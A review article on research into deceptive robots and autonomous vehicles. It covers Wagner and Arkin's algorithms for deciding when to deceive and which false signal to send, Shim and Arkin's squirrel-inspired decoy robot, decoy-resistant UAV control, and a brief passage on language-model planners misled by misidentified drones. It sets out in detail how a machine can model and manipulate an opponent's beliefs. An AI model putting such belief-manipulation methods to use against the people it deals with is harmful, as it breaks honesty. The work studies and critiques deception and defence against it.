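# Deception by robots and autonomous vehicles against opponents

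## What it means for a machine to deceive an opponent

Robot deception is a branch of robotics and control engineering. Its researchers build machines that mislead a rival, and machines that still make good decisions when a rival tries to mislead them. Most of the work dates from the mid-2000s or later. US military agencies funded much of it, and its methods come from biology, game theory and the mathematics of decisions under uncertainty.

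*Biologically-Inspired Deceptive Behavior for a Robot* (Shim and Arkin, 2012) describes one such machine, a simulated robot that copies squirrels. It gathers items, stores them in several places and travels between the stores to check on them. When it detects a competitor, it starts visiting places where it has stored nothing, so the competitor, which is trying to find the stores, sees it lingering at the wrong spots.

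The other main case comes from air warfare. *Robustness Against Deception in Unmanned Vehicle Decision Making* (McEneaney and Singh, 2007) studies a computer that directs uncrewed combat aircraft against tanks advancing on a valuable site. The enemy can move real tanks stealthily along one route while showing decoys on another. The computer must decide where to send the aircraft using only its sensor reports, which might indicate several tanks on the right and hardly any on the left.

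### The definition and its five steps

The robotics papers take their definition from Bond and Robinson's 1988 article on the evolution of deception: "a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator". Wagner and Arkin chose it in *Acting Deceptively* (2011) because it is broad. It covers both conscious and unconscious deceivers, so biologists can apply it to plants and fireflies, whereas stricter definitions require a deliberate attempt or an intention. The 2025 survey *AI Deception* also draws on biology, basing its formal definition on signalling theory from the study of animals.

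"Communication" here includes actions, objects left in view and the colour of a body as well as messages, and "false signal" can refer to any of them. "Tends to benefit" describes the usual result, so a decoy that fools nobody on a particular day is still a deception. A faulty sensor reading is not a deception, since nobody sent it and nobody stands to gain. On a strict reading, a placebo that a doctor gives purely for the patient's good is not one either, though Shim and Arkin, in *Robot Deception and Squirrel Behavior* (2014), cite placebos as a case where people deceive for the benefit of the deceived. This complication rarely arises between opponents.

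Wagner and Arkin call the two parties the deceiver and the mark, and they draw five steps out of the definition:

1. The deceiver selects a false signal.
2. The deceiver transmits it.
3. The mark receives it.
4. The mark interprets it.
5. The interpretation influences what the mark does next.

Their example is a camouflaged grasshopper. Biological processes colour its body like rock and moss, and reflected light carries the colour to a predator's eyes. The predator concludes that no grasshopper is there and does not attack. The grasshopper need not know any of this. The enemy with decoy tanks follows the same sequence. It chooses a road and displays the decoys there, the sensors detect them, the computer classifies them as an attack, and the aircraft fly to the wrong road.

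The sequence is useful mainly because it shows where a deception can fail. Wagner and Arkin note that colour camouflage will not deceive a robot that relies on infrared; the robot never receives the signal. A mark that does receive the signal may have learned to distrust it. A mark with only one road to guard will guard it whatever it concludes, so even a convincing decoy gains the deceiver nothing.

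### Deceiving and withstanding deception

The squirrel robot sends false signals, while the aircraft computer is only a possible target of them. McEneaney and Singh study how the computer should act when the enemy may have arranged part of what it observes. Sending false signals and deciding how to act when signals may be false are separate engineering tasks, but both are called deception, and the literature often fails to distinguish them.

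Ornik and Topcu (2018), in *Deception in Optimal Control*, begin with a list of fields where deception occurs, including "bio-inspired robotics" and "vehicle decision making". For the first they cite Shim and Arkin's 2014 report on the squirrel robot, and for the second a 2005 conference paper by McEneaney and Singh, *Deception in Autonomous Vehicle Decision Making in an Adversarial Environment*. In McEneaney and Singh's 2007 paper, at least, only the enemy deceives, although a reader who knew only the 2005 title or the list that cites it could easily suppose that McEneaney and Singh had designed a vehicle that deceives.

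Deceiving an opponent and resisting deception depend on each other. Nobody can test a controller against deception without a deceiver, so McEneaney and Singh had to give their simulated enemy stealth and decoys. Wagner and Arkin's central thesis is that a robot must have specific knowledge of its mark to deceive it effectively. But success means different things in the two tasks. Shim and Arkin timed how long the competitor took to find and raid a store, while McEneaney and Singh counted what the defending side had lost by the end of the game. A good result in one task is almost no evidence of ability in the other, so a robot that protects its own stores well might still be fooled by a decoy.

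The cases can also differ in what the opponent does not know. Ornik and Topcu contrast their work with Singh's 2006 doctoral dissertation, where deception exploits the opponent's ignorance of the state of the system, such as where the tanks really are. In their own running example, robbers are heading for one of several banks, and the police may see every move the robbers make without knowing which bank they intend to rob.

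### Finite-state machines

The squirrel robot is controlled by a finite-state machine, the simplest of the tools that recur in this work. A finite-state machine has a fixed list of states, each with its own behaviour, and a list of triggers that switch it from one state to another. Shim and Arkin call it a "finite state acceptor". Their robot starts in a caching state, in which it looks for items and puts them in stores. Once the number of items in a store passes a threshold, the robot switches to patrolling. It patrols the empty places if it detects a competitor, and the full ones otherwise.

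Such a machine can act partly at random, as the squirrel robot does when it picks its next stop from set probabilities. But it has no variable that represents what the competitor has concluded so far. The designer decided in advance that visits to empty places would mislead a watcher, and the robot carries out that plan.

### Beliefs and Bayes' rule

To reason about a mark's conclusions, or to protect a machine's own, a designer needs a way to write them down. In the technical sense, a belief is the set of probabilities that an agent assigns to the possible states of the world. (Ornik and Topcu use the word more loosely to include a single best guess.) Bayes' rule updates a belief after an observation. The agent multiplies each state's old probability by the probability of getting that observation in that state, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the new probabilities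 add up to 1.

Suppose that an attack is equally likely to come by the left road or the right road, and that a sensor names the correct road 80% of the time. The sensor reports "right". The belief that the attack is coming by the right road becomes

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

If the sensor reported "right" again, and its errors were independent, the belief would rise to about 0.94.

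All this depends on the 80%, and a deceiver goes to work on exactly that number. In McEneaney and Singh's version of the rule, the probability of an observation depends on the true state, on the defender's own action (where it sends its sensors, say) and on the enemy's action. Now let the enemy be good at its job. Whenever it attacks on the left, it hides those tanks and shows so many decoys on the right that the sensor reports "right" every time. When it attacks on the right, the sensor still reports "right" 80% of the time. After a report of "right", the correct belief in an attack on the right is

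(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 1.0 × 0.5) = 0.4 / 0.9 ≈ 0.44.

The report is now weak evidence for an attack on the left. A controller designed without decoys in mind will still compute 0.8, because it does the arithmetic correctly but starts from a wrong number. The defender cannot simply correct that number, because it does not see the enemy's action and so does not know how much to trust the sensor.

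### Markov decision processes and value functions

A machine needs more than a belief to decide what to do. Engineers commonly use a Markov decision process, a model of an agent that acts repeatedly in an uncertain world. Ornik and Topcu define it by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and a table of transition probabilities, which gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. Each combination of state and action also has a reward (or a cost), and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over time. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

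That model has one decision-maker. McEneaney and Singh need two, Blue and Red, so their transition probabilities depend on the actions of both, which makes their model a stochastic game. Red knows the true state, and Blue has to infer it from observations.

A value function assigns to each state the future cost or reward that an agent can expect under good play. The usual way to compute it is to work backwards from the final moment, when the value of a state is the cost of ending there. One step earlier, the agent averages the values of the states that each action might lead to and takes the action with the best average, which becomes the value of the earlier state. The calculation then moves back another step. Against an opponent, it also has to allow for the opponent's best reply, so Blue picks the action with the lowest expected cost, assuming that Red will try to maximize that cost.

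With hidden information, the value has to depend on the belief as well. Suppose the defender loses 10 points for sending the aircraft to the wrong road and none for sending them to the correct one. With no report, the belief is 0.5 and the expected loss is 5 points, whichever road the defender picks. Without decoys, a report of "right" raises the belief to 0.8, so the defender sends the aircraft right and the expected loss falls to 2. With decoys, a controller that relies on the sensor still sends the aircraft right and calculates an expected loss of 2, but its true expected loss is about 5.6, which is worse than the 5 points it would lose on average by choosing a road at random.

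The calculation is easy with two roads, but in a realistic game a belief covers many states and can take infinitely many values. McEneaney and Singh warn that even simple games become hard to analyse once the players' observations are imperfect. Researchers have since put much of their effort into making the calculation feasible on a computer.

### From 2005 to 2026

Mathematical work on deception predates work on deceptive robots. Ornik and Topcu cite a 1987 study of pursuit games in which deception or interruptions affect what a player observes. McEneaney and Singh published their first paper on vehicles in 2005, followed by Singh's dissertation in 2006 and their comparison of three aircraft controllers in 2007. Also in 2007, Floreano and colleagues published experiments in which robots evolved misleading signals about food. In *Robots that Need to Mislead* (2012), Arkin counts these experiments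 among the earliest work on robot deception.

The next work came from Arkin's own laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In 2009 Wagner and Arkin published a first paper on when a robot should deceive, followed by the full account in 2011. The simulated squirrel robot and a study of bluffing in flocks of birds appeared in 2012. In his overview that year, a review of research for the US Navy, Arkin called the field "still in its infancy" and identified deception sustained over longer periods as the unsolved part. By 2014 Shim and Arkin had moved the squirrel behaviour from simulation to real robots.

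Ornik and Topcu's 2018 paper belongs to a more mathematical line of work, in which the deceiver plans its movements around what an observer will infer from them. According to *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning* (2025), existing methods assumed an observer who could not affect the deceiver's surroundings. That paper considers an observer who can intervene and obstruct the deceiver. The observer in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) can learn, as the title indicates. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) adds false destinations that move while the agent is travelling. *Deception in Reach-Avoid Game with Unknown Heterogeneous Attackers Speed Information* (2026) deals with attackers whose speeds the other side does not know.

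Research on withstanding deception has also increased. In *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems*, Francos, Garces and colleagues (2026) consider a team of robots in which some report false locations. Their monitor combines a measure of trust in each reported position, calibrated on real GPS spoofing data, with evidence of how each robot carries out its tasks. The planner then drops the robots that the monitor flags.

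Language models can also be targets of deception. In one test in *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), a planner running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash mistook a civilian drone for a hostile one and committed an agent to capturing it. By Bond and Robinson's definition this was not deception, since the drone's operator gained nothing from the mistake, but an enemy could exploit the same weakness. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) comes closer to real deception. Five teams of language models defended a perimeter against intruding drones, and for each intruder the experimenters showed them a picture of a drone built from a taxidermied bird. The experimenters deliberately chose pictures in which the drones look artificial. Two of the four show a drone in somebody's hand, one shows a drone on an office desk, and none shows a drone in flight.

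## Deciding when to deceive and which false signal to send

Throughout their work on deception, Wagner and Arkin use the example of a valuable robot that has to hide because attackers are about to overrun its military base. If the attackers find it, they gain its hardware and whatever information it holds. The robot can improve its chances by leaving muddy tracks that lead to a hiding place it is not using. To do this, it has to recognise that the situation calls for deception, which most situations do not, and choose a false signal that will mislead this particular enemy.

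Wagner and Arkin (2009) published an algorithm that tests whether a situation warrants deception. Their 2011 article repeats the test and adds an algorithm for choosing the false signal. They want the robot to deceive selectively because a robot that cannot deceive may not survive a conflict, but people may judge one that deceives too often to be unreliable or malicious.

### Measuring dependence and conflict

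Both algorithms start from an outcome matrix, a table of what each of two agents gains or loses for every pair of actions. The robot fills in the table from a model of itself and a model of its partner. The partner model holds features that let the robot recognise the partner, a list of the partner's possible actions, and an estimate of what the partner gets from each pair of actions.

Wagner and Arkin use Bond and Robinson's definition of deception to identify which outcome tables warrant it. If two agents wanted the same outcome, a true signal would help both, so a useful false signal implies a conflict of interest. The deceiver must also benefit, which is possible only if its result depends on what the mark does. For example, a robot has no reason to lay a false trail if it loses nothing when soldiers find it.

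They express these conditions with two quantities from interdependence theory, which the social psychologists Kelley and Thibaut developed in the 1970s to explain how people affect one another's rewards and costs. Interdependence is how far an agent's result depends on the other agent. Correspondence is how far the two agents' interests agree. Wagner and Arkin (2008), in *Analyzing social situations for human–robot interaction*, set out the arithmetic for a robot. When each side has two actions, the robot splits the variation in the deceiver's results into three effects:

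- B is the effect of the deceiver's own choice: its average result when it takes one action, minus its average result when it takes the other.
- P is the effect of the mark's choice on the deceiver, calculated in the same way.
- J is the joint effect: the deceiver's average result when the two agents take matching actions, minus its average result when they take different ones.

The mark's results give three corresponding numbers: b for the effect of the mark's own choice, p for the effect of the deceiver's choice on the mark, and j for the joint effect. Then

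interdependence = (P² + J²) / (B² + P² + J²)

correspondence = 2(Bp + Pb + Jj) / (B² + P² + J² + b² + p² + j²)

Interdependence runs from 0 to 1, and is 0 when the mark's choice makes no difference to the deceiver. In a peaceful example from the 2008 paper, a robot clears hazards at a toxic spill and a human operator rescues victims, and neither needs the other. Correspondence runs from −1, for complete conflict, to 1, for complete agreement. The product Bp shows why conflict gives negative values. It multiplies the effect of the deceiver's choice on the deceiver by the effect of the same choice on the mark, so it is negative whenever the choice helps one and hurts the other.

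In their 2011 article Wagner and Arkin have the test return "true" when interdependence is above 0.49 and correspondence is below −0.33.

### Five familiar games

The prisoner's dilemma is a standard example in game theory. Each agent can cooperate or refuse, and each does better by refusing, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Wagner and Arkin use these numbers, with the deceiver's result first:

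| | Mark cooperates | Mark refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiver cooperates | 8, 8 | 0, 12 |
| Deceiver refuses | 12, 0 | 4, 4 |

The deceiver averages 4 when it cooperates and 8 when it refuses, so B = −4. It averages 10 when the mark cooperates and 2 when the mark refuses, so P = 8. It averages 6 whether the two choices match or differ, so J = 0. Interdependence is 64 / (16 + 64) = 0.8. The table is symmetric, so the mark's three numbers are the same, and correspondence is 2(−32 − 32) / 160 = −0.8. Both values pass, and the test returns "true".

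In the competitive situation, one agent's gain is the other's loss. Each gets 6 if both make the same choice. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 12. Cooperating therefore lowers an agent's own payoff by 6 on average and raises its rival's by 6. This gives an interdependence of 36 / 72 = 0.5, which only just passes the test, and a correspondence of −1, which also passes. In the cooperative situation, each agent gets 12 if both cooperate, 6 if one does and 0 if neither does. Interdependence is again 0.5, but correspondence is 1, so the test returns "false".

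Wagner and Arkin applied the test to two more games. In the trust situation, cooperation is best for both agents, but an agent that expects the other to refuse should refuse too. In Chicken, each agent chooses between a safe action and a risky one. Each gets 8 if both play safe and 0 if both take the risk. If only one takes the risk, it gets 12 and the other gets 4.

| Situation | Interdependence | Correspondence | Result at 0.49 and −0.33 | Published verdict |
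|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.5 | 1.0 | No | No |
| Competitive | 0.5 | −1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Trust | 1.0 | 0.2 | No | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.8 | −0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Chicken | 1.0 | 0.2 | No | Yes/No |

Trust and Chicken get identical scores, so the test cannot distinguish them. Wagner and Arkin enter "yes/no" for Chicken because the answer depends on how much larger the risky action's payoff is. The formula does depend on this, since with values of 20 and 1 instead of 12 and 4, Chicken scores 0.88 and −0.42 and passes.

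They offer the five verdicts as preliminary evidence that the test identifies the situations in which people deceive. They compared the verdicts with their own remarks about human behavior, for example that poker players deceive each other and teammates rarely do. They did not study any people, and they say that a firm conclusion would need much better psychological evidence.

The games also raise a problem that Wagner and Arkin do not discuss. In the prisoner's dilemma, whatever the deceiver does, the mark does better by refusing, getting 12 instead of 8 or 4 instead of 0. Refusing is also always better in the competitive situation. A mark that knows its own payoffs will therefore refuse in both games, so a false hint about the deceiver's next move gains the deceiver nothing. The deceiver would have to mislead the mark about the payoffs. In Chicken, however, a mark that expects the deceiver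 to take the risk does best to play safe, which gives the deceiver 12. A bluff can work there, but with the standard numbers it fails the test. Wagner and Arkin describe their two conditions as necessary but not sufficient, because the deceiver also needs a signal that will change the mark's choice. Chicken suggests that conflict, as they measure it, may not be necessary.

The test also fits awkwardly with one of Wagner and Arkin's proposed applications, in which a search and rescue robot deceives a panicking victim to calm them or get them to cooperate. The robot and the victim share the goal of getting the victim out alive, so their interests largely agree and the test would normally return "false". Wagner and Arkin reply that a helper's goals and a patient's goals sometimes conflict. This difficulty mostly disappears between opponents, because their interests conflict.

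### The threshold of 0.49

The 2009 paper sets the interdependence threshold at 0.66. One preprint of Wagner and Arkin's 2011 article gives the same figure, while another gives 0.49. The competitive situation has an interdependence of 0.5, so it meets the threshold at 0.49 but not at 0.66, although the 2009 paper lists it as a situation that warrants deception.

A threshold of 0.49 gives the published result for the competitive case, but it conflicts with Wagner and Arkin's explanation of the cooperative one. They say the cooperative situation fails because its interdependence is below 0.49 and its correspondence is above −0.33. Its interdependence is 0.5, so it still fails, but only because of its correspondence.

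Wagner and Arkin don't derive the two thresholds but call them application-specific constants. A designer who used the test would have to set them, and some of the results would depend on the values chosen.

### A thousand random situations

Wagner and Arkin generated 1,000 outcome matrices with random values to find out how much a robot gains from the test. Two simulated agents, a deceiver and a mark, chose actions from each matrix. The actions were defined only by their payoffs and did not represent behaviors such as hiding or searching.

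The experiment had three conditions. With no deception, both agents chose the action that looked best in the true matrix. With perfect deception, the deceiver applied the test to each matrix and, whenever the test returned "true", replaced the mark's matrix with a false one. The mark then chose from the false matrix and the deceiver from the true one. With imperfect deception, the mark used the false matrix 80% of the time and the true matrix the other 20%.

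Of the 1,000 matrices, 191 (19.1%) met the conditions for deception. The deceiver earned significantly more on average when its deception always worked than when it did not deceive (p < 0.01), and also significantly more when its deception worked 80% of the time. The whole gain came from those 191 matrices, because in the other 809 the deceiver behaved exactly as it did without deception.

The same 19.1% appears with both thresholds, 0.66 and 0.49. The lower threshold should let more matrices through, so separate runs would have produced the same figure only by coincidence. The percentage does not show which threshold Wagner and Arkin used. With normally distributed values, about 17% of matrices pass at 0.66 and about 21% at 0.49, and a sample of 1,000 could plausibly give 19.1% in either case.

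Wagner and Arkin concede that the experiment may look trivial, since deception by definition tends to benefit the deceiver. They answer that nobody knew how large the benefit was, how often an agent would have to deceive to obtain it, or how quickly it would shrink when some deceptions failed. Those are reasonable questions, but the simulation provides little evidence about whether the test selects the right situations. An agent that deceived in all 1,000 situations with perfect success would presumably have earned at least as much, because lying carried no penalty. The payoffs omit the harm to a robot's reputation, which was Wagner and Arkin's reason for making the robot deceive selectively.

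In Georgia Tech's September 2010 press release, *Researchers Give Robots the Capability for Deceptive Behavior*, Wagner says that robots that recognise the need for deception have an advantage over robots that do not. The simulation supports the narrower claim that an agent earns more if it can control what its rival believes in about a fifth of situations than if it never can.

### Building the false picture

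The simulation gave the mark a false matrix directly. A real robot has to create one in the mark's mind through an action the mark can observe before deciding what to do. Tracks, for example, are useless once the soldier has chosen where to search. The signal-selection algorithm in the 2011 article determines what the deceiver wants the mark to believe, then searches for an action that will bring the mark close to that belief.

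Suppose a hider can use a left, centre or right corridor, and a seeker has time to search only one. The seeker gains 10 points if it finds the hider and loses 10 if it does not, and the hider's points are the reverse. The hider has chosen the left corridor, so in the true matrix searching left is worth +10 to the seeker, and searching the centre or right is worth −10.

The algorithm first finds the seeker's action that would hurt the hider most, which is searching left. It subtracts a constant from the seeker's payoff for that action and adds a constant to the payoffs for the others. Wagner and Arkin set both constants to 20 in their experiments, which makes searching left appear to be worth −10 and searching the centre or the right appear to be worth +10. They call the result the induced matrix, the false outcome matrix that the hider wants the seeker to act on.

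No honest reading of any evidence could produce exactly this matrix, because the seeker would have to be sure of finding the hider in the centre and equally sure of finding it on the right. The hider can only look for the signal that comes closest. For each signal in its repertoire it carries out these steps:

1. It predicts what the seeker will believe after observing the signal.
2. It uses that belief to recalculate what the seeker expects from searching each corridor.
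3. It compares the recalculated matrix with the induced matrix and keeps the signal that gives the best match.

The hider then sends the chosen signal and goes to its real hiding place. The seeker forms its own picture of the situation, which may differ from the one the hider predicted, and uses it to choose the most promising place to search.

Wagner and Arkin first compared two matrices by measuring the distance between them cell by cell. This gave equal weight to every difference, including those that would not affect the seeker's choice. They later averaged the seeker's payoff for each corridor over all the hider's possible locations and compared those averages instead.

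### Three clues on the right

The prediction in step 1 needs a model of how the seeker draws conclusions. Wagner and Arkin use a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables influence which others, with a probability attached to each influence. In their network, the hider's location influences where the seeker finds a heat signature, hears a sound and sees tracks. The hider can fake all three clues.

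If the hider puts heat, sound and tracks all in the right corridor, the network predicts that the seeker will believe "right" with probability 0.931, and each of the other two corridors with probability 0.0345.

These numbers follow from Bayes' rule if all three corridors are equally likely beforehand and each clue is three times as likely to turn up in the hider's corridor as in either of the others. Three clues on the right then make that corridor 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as likely as the left or the centre. The belief in "right" is 27 / (27 + 1 + 1) = 0.931, and the belief in each other corridor is 1 / 29 = 0.0345. One clue would raise the belief in "right" only to 0.6, and two would raise it to about 0.82.

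The hider now recalculates the seeker's payoffs. For a seeker with these beliefs, searching the right corridor is worth 0.931 × 10 − 0.069 × 10, or about 8.6 points, and searching the left or the centre is worth about −9.3. The induced matrix had −10 for the left and +10 for each of the others, so the payoff for the centre is about 19 points too low. That does not matter to a hider in the left corridor, because the seeker expects the highest payoff on the right and goes there. Clues in the centre would work equally well.

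All this assumes that the seeker takes the clues at face value. Wagner and Arkin regard predicting how information will change someone's beliefs as arguably the hardest part of ordinary human deception, and they point out that it can lead to an endless loop. The hider knows that the tracks are fake, the seeker knows that the hider might fake them, the hider knows that the seeker knows this, and so on. Their hider does not consider whether the seeker suspects that the tracks are fake.

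### Knowing what the seeker can sense

Wagner and Arkin tested their thesis about knowledge of the mark with a game of hide-and-seek in the same three corridors, run in MissionLab, a program that simulates groups of robots.

The seekers differed in their sensors. An infrared sensor could detect a false heat signature, an auditory sensor a false sound, and a camera false tracks. The eight types of seeker covered every combination of these sensors, from none to all three. At the start of each game, the program picked a seeker type at random. The hider then chose a corridor at random and selected one of the three kinds of false signal.

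Wagner and Arkin varied how much the hider could find out about the seeker first. The hider could ask up to three yes-or-no questions, one about each of the seeker's sensors, and the seeker always answered truthfully. The questions, which Wagner and Arkin do not present as realistic, stand in for something like recognising a camera or a microphone on the seeker's body, which was beyond the scope of their work.

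A seeker searching at random would find the hider in about 33% of games. The seeker found it in 22% of games when the hider asked no questions and in 5% when it asked all three. Wagner and Arkin report these results as successful deception rates of 78% and 95%, with margins of about 5 and 3 points respectively.

Those margins are too small for the sample the article describes, thirty runs for each number of questions. Thirty games cannot produce a rate of 95%, and a rate of 78% from thirty games would have a margin of about 15 points. Each "run" probably contained several games. Thirty games for each of the eight seeker types would make 240 games for each number of questions, which would fit the published margins.

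The design explains most of the improvement. With three questions, the hider always knows of a sensor to target if the seeker has one. Only the seeker without sensors cannot be deceived, and it finds the hider by luck a third of the time. It plays an eighth of the games, so the lowest overall success rate to expect for seekers is about 4%, and the measured rate was 5%. With no questions, a hider that picks one kind of signal at random has a 50% chance of picking one that the seeker can detect. If every detected signal worked, the seeker would succeed in about 17% of games, somewhat less than the measured 22%.

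Knowing about the seeker helped here because the hider had to choose between signals. If it could have left heat, sound and tracks together, as in the worked example, it would have reached every seeker with at least one sensor and would not have needed that knowledge. Real deceivers often have to choose too, because decoys cost money and take time to set up, but the size of the improvement depends on how many signals they can send.

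Surprisingly, the seeker without sensors was the hardest to deceive, with a deception rate of about 66%, no better than chance. Seekers with one sensor were deceived significantly more often. Seekers with two did not differ significantly from seekers with one, although the deception rate tended to rise with the number of sensors. Sensors made seekers worse in this game because every clue they could detect was false. A real hider also gives off true signals, such as heat and noise, which a seeker with good sensors would sometimes detect.

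Wagner and Arkin conclude that the results connect deception with theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and believe. But the hider learned a list of the seeker's sensors, which it used to determine whether the seeker would receive a signal. The hider's model already included how the seeker would interpret the signal, and the experiment did not vary this.

The camouflaged grasshopper seems to contradict Wagner and Arkin's thesis that a deceiver needs knowledge of the mark. They answer that the grasshopper has implicit knowledge of its predators, since its camouflage suits the eyes it has to deceive. This is a fair description of camouflage, but it makes the thesis very hard to refute, because any deception that works can count as containing implicit knowledge of the mark.

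### Hide-and-seek with real robots

Wagner and Arkin then moved the game into a laboratory. The hider and seeker were both Rovios, small wheeled robots made by the toy company WowWee, with a webcam on an extendable neck. Blue, red and green markers stood along the routes to three hiding places. A robot on its way to a hiding place usually knocked over at least one marker, so the pattern of fallen markers was a clue to where it had gone.

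Before the trials, the hider drove to each hiding place ten times and recorded which markers fell. On the way to the centre, it hit only the red marker, and did so every time. On the way to the left, it hit the blue marker eight times and the red one five times. It seldom hit anything on the way to the right. The seeker made its own thirty trips and got somewhat different results. For example, it hit the red marker on only half its trips to the centre.

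If only the red marker is down, the hider should expect the seeker to search the centre. The article gives the hider's expectation as 0.94 for the centre, 0.06 for the left and 0 for the right, but these values come from the seeker's table. The hider was supposed to use its own table, which gives about 0.85 for the centre. The mix-up makes no practical difference here, since under both tables the seeker is most likely to search the centre.

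To deceive the seeker, the hider headed toward one hiding place, knocked over the markers on the way to it, and changed course after passing them. The seeker looked at the markers through its webcam, calculated the most probable hiding place, and went there.

The deception worked in 15 of 20 trials, or 75%. All five failures came from the hider's driving errors. In two of them, it meant to knock over the red marker to suggest it was heading for the centre, but it missed every marker. In the seeker's table, a row of standing markers indicates that the hider went right, so the hider was presumably hiding there. In the other three, it accidentally hit a marker that gave away its real position. The hider produced the wrong pattern in seven trials, but in two of them the deception still worked.

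The 75% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. A seeker that ignored the markers and guessed would go to the wrong place two-thirds of the time, and would have about a 30% chance of being wrong in at least 15 of 20 trials. The 13 trials in which the hider produced the pattern it intended are stronger evidence. The seeker went to the wrong place in all of them, and a guessing seeker would have only about a 0.5% chance of doing that.

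Wagner and Arkin did not run trials with an honest hider, one that drives straight to its hiding place, but their two tables allow an estimate. If the markers fall independently of each other, the seeker would find an honest hider about 87% of the time. It found the deceptive one 25% of the time. Changing course after passing the markers seems to have protected the hider well compared with leaving a true trail, though the result is hard to distinguish from what the hider could expect against a seeker with no clues.

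The trials did not test whether a robot can recognise when to deceive. Hide-and-seek with two hiding places is an extreme case of dependence and conflict, scoring 1 for interdependence and −1 for correspondence, so the situation test returns "true" every time. No people took part either, although Georgia Tech stated in a press release that the results apply to interactions between humans and robots as well as between robots. The trials did add noise. In the simulation the hider's signal always came out as intended, but a real Rovio got it wrong in seven of 20 trials.

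### What the designer has to supply

The signal-selection algorithm leaves several hard parts of the problem to the designer, such as providing the finite set of false signals that it searches. In the laboratory, the hider learned which markers went with which route, but Wagner and Arkin had already devised the trick of setting off towards one place and hiding in another. They write that the question of how a robot might come up with such a trick "remains open".

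The hider also needs to know the seeker's goal and how the seeker reasons. Both robots assume that a hider's position causes the pattern of clues, and use the same kind of network to infer the position from the clues. If an enemy weighed evidence differently, the hider's prediction might be wrong, and the algorithm has no step for detecting the error.

The game is also one-shot. Neither robot updates its model of the other between games, so the seeker cannot learn that fallen markers are unreliable evidence. Wagner and Arkin chose this to keep the experiment from becoming a contest between learning algorithms. They also left out a control algorithm, and they warn that a high success rate may only reflect a seeker that is easy to deceive.

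In later work a robot acquired some of the missing knowledge by itself. *Lies and Deception* (Wagner, 2016) applied the same framework to spoken lies, using a small humanoid robot called NAO. The robot looked at a playing card, a person guessed its colour, and the robot, without showing the card, said whether the guess was right. In the competitive version the robot gained 10 points when the person believed they had guessed wrong, and lost 10 otherwise. A robot that considered only its own points lied every time the person guessed correctly and never when they guessed wrongly. This behaviour came from the payoffs, as Wagner had not given the robot an explicit model of lying.

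He then allowed the person to challenge the announcement. A robot caught lying lost 20 points, so the value of a lie now depended on how suspicious the person was. If an unchallenged lie earns 10 points, lying gains points on average only if people challenge fewer than one lie in three. People in green uniforms challenged 20% of the time and people in orange uniforms 80% of the time, on a schedule Wagner had fixed in advance. The robot did not know these rates at the start. It played six rounds with each person, revised its estimate of how likely that person was to challenge, and grouped people with similar estimates. Then it learned which uniform went with which group, so that it could estimate a newcomer's suspicion from the colour of their uniform before the first round.

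## A robot that guards supplies the way squirrels guard food

Wagner and Arkin left open how a robot might invent a deceptive trick, and Shim and Arkin avoided the problem by borrowing one from squirrels. Their robot does none of the calculations in Wagner and Arkin's algorithms. Whenever it sees a rival, it deceives by visiting places where it has stored nothing. A designer who borrows a tactic like this relies on natural selection to have tested it, so it matters what squirrels do and whether it works for them.

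### False burials

Eastern grey squirrels are scatter hoarders. They bury nuts one at a time over a wide area instead of keeping a single larder, so they cannot watch all their stores at once. *Baffling the Bandits* (Newman, 2008) puts the area at up to seven acres and cites estimates that some squirrels lose as much as a quarter of their buried food to other squirrels of the same species.

*Cache protection strategies of a scatter-hoarding rodent* (Steele and colleagues, 2008) reports that squirrels burying food near other squirrels also covered over empty sites, and that this reduced theft by people standing in for thieves. *Challenges faced by foraging Eastern grey squirrels, Sciurus carolinensis* (Jayne, 2014), a doctoral thesis, describes the behavior in more detail. The squirrel digs a hole, appears to push a nut into it, covers the hole with soil, pats it down and leaves with the nut.

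Steele told Newman that he first noticed the behaviour about 25 years earlier, when he sent students to dig up seeds that squirrels had just buried and the students had trouble finding some of them. In Pennsylvania, where he works, a squirrel would sometimes make several false burials before the real one. In Connecticut, his co-author Sylvia Halkin saw that squirrels usually buried the food first, moved away, and then pulled leaves or soil over another spot, often without digging a hole.

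To measure the effect of false burials, Steele had observers watch squirrels bury acorns and then try to find the acorns. When the squirrels had made false burials, the observers found the acorns one time in ten, and their successful searches took more than twice as long as searches for ordinary burials. Newman gives no success rate for ordinary burials, so the size of the reduction is unclear. Other habits could also account for some of the observers' difficulty, because the squirrels chose when to make false burials and, according to Jayne, squirrels with an audience also interrupted their digging more often and stored food where it was harder to see.

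Northern Woodlands' *Sneaky Squirrels* presents the discovery as the first evidence of a rodent deceiving cache robbers in this way, as ravens and a few other birds do. It is unclear whether squirrels intend to deceive. Jayne notes that Steele and colleagues thought it premature to call the behaviour "cognitively tactical", and her own experiment suggests a simpler explanation.

Jayne let captive squirrels bury nuts alone, in front of another squirrel, or in front of a human, and in some conditions she took the buried nuts. She counted curtailed digs, which are holes a squirrel starts but abandons before burying a nut. The squirrels made more of these when another squirrel was watching than when a human was, and more after they had lost nuts. Since an audience and a theft had similar effects, Jayne suggests that the squirrels may have been unsure where to bury the nut. A curtailed dig is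 less elaborate than a full false burial, so her result does not settle what the American squirrels were doing. Earlier field studies in Britain had found no false burials, though Jayne recorded one possible case in Devon.

The squirrel's intentions matter less to a robot designer than the result. By Bond and Robinson's definition, a squirrel that leaves convincing empty sites out of indecision still deceives its rivals if those sites tend to protect its food.

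### Do squirrels steal by watching?

A false burial can mislead only a thief that is watching, and there is little evidence that squirrels steal by watching others bury food. Jayne cites a 2014 field study in which Steele and colleagues saw grey squirrels watch others from the treetops and then come down to steal. Hopewell, Leaver and colleagues (2009), in *Grey squirrels (Sciurus carolinensis) show a feature-negative effect specific to social learning*, call the reports in Steele's 2008 paper anecdotal.

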